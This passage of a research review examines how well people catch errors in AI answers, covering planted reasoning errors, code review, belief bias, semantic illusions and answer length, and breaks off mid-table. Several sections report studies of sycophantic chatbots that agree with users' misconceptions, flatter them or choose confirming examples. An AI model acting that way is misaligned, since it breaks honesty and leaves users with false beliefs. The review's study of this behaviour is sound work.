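Even so, people probably miss more reasoning errors than this in ordinary use. The students knew their job was to find errors, and they spent about a minute on a few lines of text. Zhou and colleagues wanted to study checking rather than problem-solving, so they deliberately chose problems meant for children, which most undergraduates could have solved themselves to compare answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a diagnosis usually has no answer of their own to compare.

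The nine-to-one ratio of flawed to correct solutions probably also helped students find errors. A student who had found errors in the first four solutions had good reason to expect one in the fifth. Most of a good chatbot's answers are right, so its users may stop looking for errors. The false-alarm rate is also based on only one correct solution per student, so the study provides little evidence about whether students could tell correct solutions from flawed ones or were just suspicious of all of them.

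These rates also cover more than reasoning errors. In this report, a wrong calculation counts as a factual slip, invented information as a fabrication, and a missing step as an omission. The wrong operations and wrong formulas are closest to the flaw in the tile solution.

### Does more structure help?

The interactive displays suggest that people find errors more easily when the reasoning has more structure. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-5 solve school mathematics problems, logic problems and factual questions that require combining several passages, with the solutions written in six layouts. They then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

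Fifty people recruited in university classes took part. In the error-finding task, each person read solutions to one problem in all six layouts. Some solutions were flawed and some were sound. The table gives the results, with the number of responses in brackets. "Located" is the share of people who picked the step containing the error, among those who picked any step in a flawed solution.

| Layout | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Faulty step located | Chosen as most helpful |
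|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96% (25 of 26) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 6% |
| Plain steps | 92% (22 of 24) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 22% |
| Several attempts and a vote | 93% (43 of 46) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 96% (23 of 24) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 26% |
| Series of smaller questions | 92% (24 of 26) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 22% |
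| General template, then solution | 96% (26 of 27) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 14% |

People flagged more than nine in ten flawed solutions in every layout, so layout made little difference to whether they noticed an error. These rates are probably far higher than in ordinary use, because people saw the same problem six times. People could spot the difference without following the argument if one version gave a figure that the others didn't.

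The layouts did affect whether people could find the faulty step. Nearly everyone found it in plain steps, but little more than half did when a plan or template came first. The gap between plain steps and the plan layout is too large to explain by chance, even with so few people. The template result is harder to interpret, because only the template and smaller-questions layouts included errors in the factual questions.

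The difference in false alarms is much less certain. Lim and colleagues warn that people see more errors that aren't there in the layouts they prefer, but the plan layout produced five false alarms out of 26 and plain steps produced two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's preferences were also partly sound. They most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best layout for finding where the reasoning went wrong, and it did nearly as well as plain steps.

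A plan or template may make errors harder to locate because the same step appears twice, in outline and in full, so a reader who senses a mistake could point to the wrong place. Many of the people who did find the faulty step could not identify what was wrong with it. Among them, 10 of the 21 who read plain steps chose the right type of error from a list, compared with none of the 12 who read the plan layout.

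The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it appeared on the screen. Their interactive displays put the problem beside the solution, listed the given values and used one color for each quantity throughout. These features reduce how much readers have to remember. Lim and colleagues had the model write the reasoning in different ways, so the more elaborate layouts gave readers extra text to check.

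Structure therefore probably helps when it makes steps easier to compare, but not when it adds more to read. The highlighted text supports this, because it did significantly better than plain text even though it was still ordinary prose. But each interactive display changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change helped.

People's trust in an AI may depend more on how certain its reasoning sounds than on how that reasoning is presented. *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), a study of people verifying facts with AI help, varied when and how people saw the AI's reasoning and found no significant effect. Expressions of certainty raised people's trust and their use of the AI's advice, while expressions of uncertainty lowered both.

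Many readers never see the full reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps, so most people have no established way to inspect them. They see a conclusion with a short justification, and an error in a hidden step can show up only as a wrong result.

### Programmers checking answers and code

Programmers have an advantage over most readers because they can run the code in an AI answer to see whether it works. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) studied how well this protects them. Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, judged answers from people and from ChatGPT to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. The programmers had 20 minutes, got through about five questions each, and could search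 the web and run code.

Programmers overlooked the errors in 39% of cases. Kabir and colleagues do not report how often programmers rejected correct ChatGPT answers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The answers also came from GPT-3.5, a model now several years old, and 52% of the 517 answers the team examined contained errors. The study is more useful for showing what kinds of error programmers faced. An answer in the table can have more than one kind of error, and the last column is an inference from the definitions.

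| Kind of error | Share of flawed answers | Example | Does running the code expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | The upload area on a web page doesn't work, and the answer discusses file paths | Only if the reader tries it on the original problem |
| Factual | 36% | The answer claims that a function solves a problem when it doesn't | Often, if the reader tests that function |
| Code | 28% | A loop runs only if a number is both below 0 and above 10 | Usually, if the reader checks the result |
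| Terminology | 12% | The label "perl" appears above code in the language Python | No |

Conceptual errors, where ChatGPT misunderstood the question, are the closest to wrong reasoning. The advice about file paths may be sound for a different problem, so a reader who checks it sentence by sentence may find nothing false. Even the code errors were rarely obvious. Only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once, while 48% were logic errors, where the code may run and give the wrong result.

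All 12 programmers tested code from at least one answer, so they did not simply trust what they read. But Kabir and colleagues observed that the programmers often missed errors they could confirm only by running code or reading long documentation. The paper does not break down the misses by kind, so it is unclear whether the programmers missed conceptual errors more often than code errors.

A newer and larger experiment isolates the logical part of the task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. The programmers judged whether AI-written assertions in short programs were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and stops the program if it isn't. About half of the assertions were wrong because of mistakes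 the models had made themselves.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. That is a detection rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, or a d′ of about 0.6. The online workers who read flawed moral reasoning had a d′ of 0.75 for omissions and about 1.5 for contradictions. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the programmers were clearly not good at this one, and those with more experience did no better.

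One assertion shows how such an error can escape notice. It tests a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. To avoid comparing a number with itself, the assertion skips every pair of equal values. This sounds sensible, but it also skips separate entries that hold the same number, which are as close as numbers can be. Given the list 2, 2 and 5 and a limit of 1, the program correctly answers yes, but the assertion rejects that answer. Only 18% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognized it as wrong.

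In another case, just 10% did. That program returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The assertion includes a condition that seems to deal with repeats, but it checks for them in the finished answer, not in the original list, where they cause the trouble. A programmer who reads the description and looks for a condition about repeats will find one and may look no further.

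Another faulty assertion left out the requirement that the numbers be whole, and programmers caught it 75% of the time. Omissions are usually hard to notice, but here programmers could check the assertion against the program's description. Each of these figures rests on only about 14 judgments, and some of the assertions were confusing. In one pair, programmers rejected the correct and incorrect assertions equally often, 82% of the time.

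### Why readers stop checking

Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a counterexample (18 of 29 cases). But in 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected a mistake and used the counterexample to confirm it. If people look for a counterexample mainly when something seems wrong, they will often not test a step that seems right.

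The times in the main experiment fit this explanation. Programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 when they accepted one. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so they had no sense of having missed an error when they did. The time difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because finding and confirming an error takes time.

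Fluent writing can keep people from suspecting an error. When Kabir and colleagues asked why people had missed errors, seven of the 12 programmers mentioned ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the team found no significant relation between knowing a topic and overlooking errors in it, though with only 12 people they could have missed a real one. People also don't always know why they believed something, so these interviews are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the wording and kept the error the same.

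*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of programmers, describes earlier research in which whether the code's logic was correct made no difference to how long people took to review it. Their eyes rested on each spot for less time when the code followed a readability rule. These shorter looks were not necessarily careless, because readable code is easier to check as well as easier to trust.

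Written explanations can reassure readers without helping them. Kaufman and colleagues showed programmers assertions, some with a plain-English comment describing what the assertion checked. Even comments that described the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy, though the researchers had expected good comments to help. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment. Programmers were right 54% of the time with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, a difference that could be due to chance, but they did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones.

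An incomplete comment is easy to follow because it leaves out part of what the reader has to check. The tile solution is easy to follow for the same reason. "Two tiles make a foot" is shorter and clearer than "two tiles laid end to end make a length of one foot", but the longer version would remind the reader that the question was about area. Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems true, can add to this effect, as can training that makes wrong answers more convincing. But readers can miss the error without either, since most have no opinion about the size of the bathroom.

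## Why do errors that fit readers' expectations escape notice?

Most people have opinions about the health, history and politics topics they ask chatbots about, and those opinions make some errors harder to notice. Readers may miss a wrong word that resembles the right one, accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true, or fail to check a claim because it matches what they already believe.

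### Wrong words that nearly fit

The Moses illusion gets its name from a 1981 experiment in which Erickson and Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people who knew that the ark was Noah's still answered "two". Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of such experiments and gives a miss rate of 52% for this one, based on only four questions. Psychologists call this failure to use what one knows *knowledge neglect*. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, report that people miss many such errors even when they later show that they know the right answer, and that missing them harms memory.

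In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser describe a common explanation, that readers rely more on what they expect a sentence to mean than on its exact words. On this account, readers miss the error in the Moses question because Moses resembles Noah, another Old Testament figure, and the rest of the question is about the ark. If this explanation is right, a wrong word that fits less well should be easier to notice. The experiments in Büttner's table support this prediction and also show that attention affects whether readers notice the error.

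| Harder to notice | Missed | Easier to notice | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related name | 29% | Loosely related name | 16% |
| Word with a similar meaning | 25% | Word with a dissimilar meaning | 10% |
| Sentence emphasizes another word | 34% | Sentence emphasizes the wrong word | 9% |
| Error in a question to answer | 52% | Error in a statement to judge true or false | 27% |
| Instructions balance speed and accuracy | 33% | Instructions stress accuracy | 18% |

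The teams used different sentences, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The table also has no false-alarm rates, and some of the improvement may come from readers being more willing to object, whether or not a sentence is wrong. The miss rate fell from 36% to 23% when one team printed the wrong word in capitals, but Büttner attributes this drop at least partly to that greater willingness.

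An error can also go unnoticed because it fits the whole situation. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% noticed that survivors wouldn't be buried when the crash involved a plane, compared with 73% to 93% when it involved a bicycle. People expect deaths after a plane crash, so a question about burial seems natural. When the question used the self-contradictory phrase "surviving dead", only 23% noticed.

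Reminding people of the facts helps them catch only slightly more errors. Reder and Kusbit (1991) had some people study the relevant facts just before the questions, and they still missed 31% of the errors, compared with 35% for facts they had not studied. They had the right name fresh in their minds but didn't compare it with the one in the question.

These experiments did not use AI answers, but a chatbot can make the same sort of mistake. For example, it might warn people with stomach ulcers against paracetamol, when the warning actually applies to ibuprofen. Both are common painkillers and the warning is familiar, so even a reader who knows which drug it applies to could miss the error.

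### Arguments with believable conclusions

People also let their beliefs stand in for logic. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether conclusions followed from short passages. One of the invalid arguments went roughly like this:

> Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

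The conclusion is true in real life, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world, both premises could be true and the conclusion would be false. The table shows how often students accepted each type of argument in three experiments.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
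| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, missing the reasoning error each time, but only 8% of those with unbelievable conclusions. When the conclusion was believable, they accepted valid arguments just as often as invalid ones, so d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was 0. For unbelievable conclusions d′ was about 1.3, although students also rejected more than half of the valid arguments. The difference was smaller in the later experiments, with d′ at 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones in the second, and 0.9 and 1.6 in the third. These values are rough because each student judged only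 one or two arguments of each type.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues set out two explanations for belief bias in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. According to the first, *selective scrutiny*, people examine an argument's logic only if they find its conclusion unbelievable. According to the second, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. They may think it is enough that the premises don't rule the conclusion out, and so judge it by whether they believe it.

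In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues gave clearer instructions, stressing that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage alone. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, almost the same share as before. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, though people can misunderstand even clear instructions.

Where people start in an argument also seems to affect how well they judge it. Lambell, Evans and Handley note in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that belief had the most influence in the 1983 experiments when students referred to the conclusion first. Students who started with the premises reasoned better. An AI answer that opens with its conclusion may therefore encourage readers to judge the argument by whether they already agree with that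 conclusion.

People don't ignore logic altogether, however. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) tested 157 people and found that participants were slower and less accurate when belief and logic conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* interprets inspection times as evidence that people process belief and logic at once and need time to resolve a conflict between them. If so, some readers who accept a bad argument have sensed that something is wrong with it.

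### Do people check what they dislike?

People can also be selective about which claims they look up. Evans and colleagues compare their results with a 1979 study by Lord, Lepper and Ross, in which people accepted at face value research that agreed with their beliefs but criticized the methods of research that did not. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers sometimes but not always. If they mostly check answers they dislike, they will miss errors in the answers they like.

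The moral-reasoning experiment found a link between agreeing with a verdict and missing errors, but could not show which caused which. *What's the Difference?* (2026) provides a more direct test in an experiment on self-diagnosis with AI. People grew more confident when the AI confirmed their diagnosis, but their confidence barely fell when it contradicted them. Many still switched to the AI's diagnosis after a contradiction, so they weren't simply dismissing unwelcome answers.

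In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found no detectable difference in how much people checked right and wrong chatbot answers. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which web pages people opened. Eighty-two people consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots checked less.

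This doesn't rule out selective scrutiny, because Yazan and colleagues did not ask what people believed before they saw the chatbot's answer. They also chose wrong answers that were common in search results, so people had little reason to suspect them. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which sounds right to anyone who knows how many people die of malaria. The right answer is a particular tigress, because "single" here means one individual animal rather than a species.

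### Chatbots that agree with their users

Some chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A sycophantic chatbot repeats a user's mistaken beliefs, so its errors fit what the user already expects.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had 24 undergraduates repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot agreed with the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one, and that 5% could be due to chance.

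One chatbot agreed with students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Students brought misconceptions to both at similar rates and relied on both about equally. But they spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice from the agreeing chatbot, compared with 3% for the correcting one. Their beliefs became more accurate only with the correcting chatbot. The difference would probably be smaller with an ordinary chatbot, because in this study a model that had seen the solutions identified the students' misconceptions and passed them to the chatbots.

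When asked afterwards how the chatbots differed, only seven of the 24 students described something like agreeableness. Five mentioned other differences and 12 had noticed none. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and some blamed their own questions for the agreeing chatbot's poor advice. Correction didn't always work either. One student insisted that a model was not overfitting (learning its training data too closely), ignored the chatbot's correct explanation, and then rated that chatbot unreliable.

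A chatbot can also mislead people without writing anything false. Suppose someone is trying to discover a rule for sets of three numbers and guesses "even numbers going up by two", when the real rule is "any rising numbers". If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, its examples are correct, but the user never sees 3, 7, 20, which also fits the real rule and would disprove the guess. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would become more certain of a guess after seeing examples chosen to fit it. In its experiment, 105 people used a GPT model with its default behavior, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. Checking each example would not have helped them, because the problem was which examples the chatbot chose.

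People may even prefer a less accurate chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and repeatedly pressed it to accept wrong answers. It was right 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to agree strongly. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or revise emails. The accuracy-first version came across as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

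The rated conversations were about opinions and writing, where there was often no false answer to catch, so those ratings are not evidence that people missed errors. Extra flattery also didn't earn higher ratings than the model's ordinary behavior. But a company that relied on user ratings would have had no reason to choose the most accurate version.

Friendliness alone may make people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer, though it did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

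### Plausible answers and experienced evaluators

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how three academic researchers judged answers from four chatbots. The evaluators tended to treat a large number of references as a sign of credibility, whether or not they were relevant. They also confused the criteria they were supposed to apply, such as correctness and depth, and relied on an overall impression instead.

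One question was about planning a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossoms when the traveler could go only in mid-May. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, suggested three cherry blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms would usually be over by then. The evaluators rarely reported misplaced information of this kind. The festivals, the blossoms and Japan were all things a reader would expect in an answer to that question.

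In the last round, some questions were about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that the charter did not exist but then listed related changes, which Oliveira and colleagues regard as speculation. None of the evaluators flagged these. This is a fairly mild failure, since the answer had already corrected the false premise.

The study had only three evaluators and no agreed list of errors, so it cannot provide a detection rate. It is better evidence of how people judge AI answers than of how often they misjudge them. The evaluators worked in communication technology and knew the purpose of the experiment, so a lack of warning does not explain their lapses.

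### Does expertise protect readers?

Knowing a subject gives readers the right fact but also stronger expectations. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of 2,318 judgments of news items by 1,054 people, political orientation did not predict accuracy but domain expertise did, which suggests that knowing a subject helps. But the scientists who checked answers about their own papers mostly overlooked invented citation details, and among the students repairing programs, familiarity with the field did not predict who noticed the sycophancy.

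In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 pathology experts, most with more than ten years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates. For cases where an expert's original and final estimates were both wrong, the study used a statistical model to measure how much the original estimate and the AI's estimate each influenced the final one.

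| | AI close to the expert's estimate, with a similar error | AI far from the expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's original estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts seem to have trusted the AI more when it shared their mistake. But the comparison is not quite fair. The first column includes only cases where all three estimates erred in the same direction, and the second has no such restriction, which could make the AI look more influential in the first column than it was. The rise in confidence is also partly reasonable, since two separate estimates that agree are usually more trustworthy than one, although here both were wrong.

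Experts were more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was close to their own first estimate. Time pressure slightly weakened this tendency, but it also made experts rely more on the AI overall, so hurrying did not make them more critical.

Knowing about chatbots may be more useful for catching their errors than knowing the topic. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, when the chatbot was wrong, people who understood more about AI and chatbots were more accurate, while those who felt familiar with the topic were less accurate and more likely to agree with the chatbot. But feeling familiar with a topic is not the same as expertise. People also rated their familiarity after answering, so accepting a plausible answer could have made the topic feel more familiar.

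### Is it reasonable to trust what fits?

Relying on prior beliefs is often sensible, because claims that contradict well-founded beliefs are more likely to be false. Evans et al. (2015) argue in *Uncertain deduction* that traditional logic experiments poorly reflect real-world reasoning, because they require people to assume the premises and treat every statement as either true or false. Someone who accepts the cigarette argument still ends up with a true belief, so the mistake does little harm unless they use the same reasoning elsewhere.

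In a made-up example, a reader gets 100 answers and has time to check 20. The reader expected 80 of the answers, and four of those are wrong. The other 20 are surprising, and six of those are wrong. Checking the surprising answers finds six of the ten errors, while checking 20 at random would find two on average. But the four remaining errors all confirm something the reader already believed.

Checking the surprising answers works less well if the chatbot adapts its answers to the reader's expectations. Suppose it replaces five true but surprising answers with false ones that the reader expects. There are now 15 errors, and the check still finds only six. An expected answer is also less likely to be true than before, because the chatbot would have given the expected answer in those five cases whatever the truth was.

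Companies may have a reason to build chatbots that confirm users' expectations. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which a company wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by having the AI tell them, in at least some cases, what they already believe. If users check all answers at the same rate, the company does best by having the AI exaggerate, which pushes its answers away from what users believe.

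## Do readers miss more errors deep in long answers?

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether readers miss more errors near the end of a long answer. There is good evidence that longer answers contain more errors, and some that people trust them more. People who say that errors hide in long answers may mean either of these, or that readers pay less attention to the later paragraphs, and each could be true without the others.

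### More claims, more errors

If each claim in an answer has probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, then all n claims are right with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The figures in the table are for p = 2% and a reader who notices half of all errors, wherever they are in the answer.

| Claims in the answer | Contains an error | Contains an error the reader misses | Flawed answers in which the reader notices an error |
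|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 51% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% | 55% |
| 60 | 70% | 45% | 64% |

The reader is equally good at spotting each error in every row, but is nine times as likely to miss at least one error in the longest answer as in the shortest. The last column shows the detection rate as most experiments measure it. This measure makes the reader look better at long answers, because long answers contain more errors to notice. A fair experiment on length has to plant the same number of errors in short and long answers, or count each error separately.

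The assumption of independence is doubtful, because errors bunch together on hard topics. If p were 4% for half of all questions and zero for the rest, the average would still be 2%, but only 46% of 60-claim answers would contain an error. In OpenAI's figures on real ChatGPT use, GPT-4o, an older model, got 12.9% of its claims wrong and made about eight claims per response. The formula predicts an error in about two-thirds of those responses, but OpenAI counted a major error in 20.6%. Bunching may explain part of the gap, but many of the errors were probably minor.

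The error rate can also rise as an answer goes on. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Their automatic checker rated 94.5% of facts correct at 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. Accuracy was 97.1% in the first sentence and 90.8% in the rest, which contained about 60 facts on average, so five or six of those would be wrong. On other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. The checker agreed with human judges on 89% of facts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it graded every length in the same way.

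Early mistakes did not cause the later ones. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the opening sentence with a false version, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. They conclude that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and falls back on less certain ones. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in long AI summaries, with unsupported statements concentrated towards the end. If readers' attention fades as they go, they will be reading least carefully where errors are most common.

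### Where readers look

No published experiment appears to have moved the same error from the beginning of an AI answer to the end. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers planted errors in different paragraphs, but they varied readers' expectations rather than the error's depth. People who had answered the chatbot's clarifying questions named the error in 23% of flawed answers when it was next to a point they had clarified, and in 37% when it was elsewhere. They may have assumed that the chatbot had correctly handled what they had just discussed.

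Eye-tracking shows where people look, but not which errors they miss. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track the gaze of 59 paid online workers as they questioned chatbots and rated the answers. On average, the workers gave the early part of an answer more attention than the rest, and they spent a larger share of their time on it when the answer was longer. Some read steadily to the end, and some barely read at all. Ordinary users may well read less, since these workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, and the team removed 24 others after checking their gaze data and written summaries.

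People also concentrate on the top of web pages. In *An Eye Tracking Study* by Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), 36 people used search pages with an AI Overview above the ordinary links. Over ten tasks, they looked at the part visible without scrolling for 340 seconds on average and at everything below it for 82 seconds, although the visible part was only 44% of the page. But the lower part consisted of links, so this doesn't show that people neglect the end of an AI answer. The participants probably skimmed the AI Overviews, since they spent only about 170 milliseconds per word on them, faster than most people read.

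One industry study measured scrolling inside AI Overviews, but its figures are unreliable. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews* gives a median scroll depth of 30% and an average of 75%, which cannot both be right. If half the users scrolled no further than 30%, the average could not be above 65% even if everyone else reached the bottom.

If readers skip the end of an answer, an error there misleads nobody unless they paste the whole answer into a report or an email. The greater danger is probably that they skim the last paragraph and pick up a wrong figure without questioning it.

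### Moving a bug from the first file to the last

The closest experiment on position comes from code review, in which programmers check one another's changes before accepting them. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 participants review a change spread over five short files. They put one bug in the first file and a different one in the last, swapped the two files for about half of the participants, and did not mention the bugs beforehand.

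One bug was a boundary error that left level 2 customers out of a discount the documentation promised to levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program run on into the wrong instructions.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary case | 61% (34 of 56) | 36% (18 of 50) |
| Missing "break" | 52% (26 of 50) | 43% (24 of 56) |

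The difference for the boundary bug is statistically significant, but the smaller difference for the missing command could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, 73% said that position had not affected whether they found the boundary bug.

This result probably applies best to long technical answers that people work through in order. It may not apply to ordinary prose, where readers can skip to the conclusion and may neglect the middle instead. Checking five files of code also takes much longer than reading most chatbot answers.

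In real software projects, the effect of position looks small. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 sets of changes and found that 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th position. That difference may have other causes. Only very large sets of changes have a 30th file, and most review tools list files alphabetically, so the later files may contain different kinds of code.

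Long sessions can also tire people. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) reports that people became less accurate at spotting fake news under sustained exposure. But they judged one item after another, which is more like checking a series of answers than reading one long answer.

### After the first error

Finding one error may make a reader less likely to find the next. Radiologists call this *satisfaction of search*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that they can be less likely to report an abnormality when they have found another in the same image than when it is the only one there.

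The name comes from an early theory that radiologists feel satisfied after finding the first abnormality and stop looking. The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports that when researchers tested this about 30 years later, radiologists spent as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one. However, a more recent experiment, *Satisfaction of search*, used a task modeled on medical images and found that people who missed the second target tended to stop early, and the cause of these misses is still disputed.

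The code-review experiment showed no such effect. Of the 52 participants who found the boundary bug, 50% also found the missing command, compared with 44% of the 54 who missed the boundary bug. But this comparison could hide an effect, because careful reviewers are more likely to find both bugs. The radiology comparison is better because it is between images with a second abnormality and images without one.

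Unlike radiologists, readers of AI answers can also throw the answer away. Someone who spots a made-up trial in the second paragraph may distrust everything after it and so catch more of the later errors. Or they may delete that sentence and feel they have checked the answer. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common.

### Longer explanations and trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether length alone makes an answer more believable (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). In the experiment on length, 179 US adults each saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Two groups saw GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and a third saw GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. All three models are now old.

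Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words) and some with none. The wording also ranged from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation, and each question appeared about equally often in every style, so answers with long explanations were no more likely to be right.

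People were nevertheless more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if the two had different effects on confidence as if they had the same effect. For short explanations against none, the Bayes factor was over 100.

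The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing, averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The analysis moderately favored no real difference between the two. Both values correspond to a d′ below 0.3, much lower than the 0.75 that Park and colleagues' readers achieved for omissions. On the probability measure, the models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations did not convey it.

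These readers mostly lacked the knowledge to use the detail. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An expert might have found mistakes in the long explanations that these readers missed. But experts can miss errors too, and several programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues said they had overlooked errors because ChatGPT's explanations were so thorough.

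Length is also a poor reason to trust an answer outside the laboratory, because *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that responses with hallucinations tend to be longer than those without.

### When detail helps

Detail can also expose an error, as when the tablet doses in the ibuprofen answer conflict with a wrong daily maximum. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the length of the answer, because 5 claims make 10 pairs and 60 make 1,770. But no one compares that many pairs, and a conflict is harder to spot when the two sentences are several paragraphs apart.

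*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found some support for a middle length. In the study, 24 professionals judged 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions, each with a step-by-step analysis and a yes/no conclusion. Seven had an error planted in the conclusion. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the team divided them into three groups by length. The table gives the study's statistical estimates, with 95% intervals for the wrong answers, and d′ values calculated from those estimates.

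| Length | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
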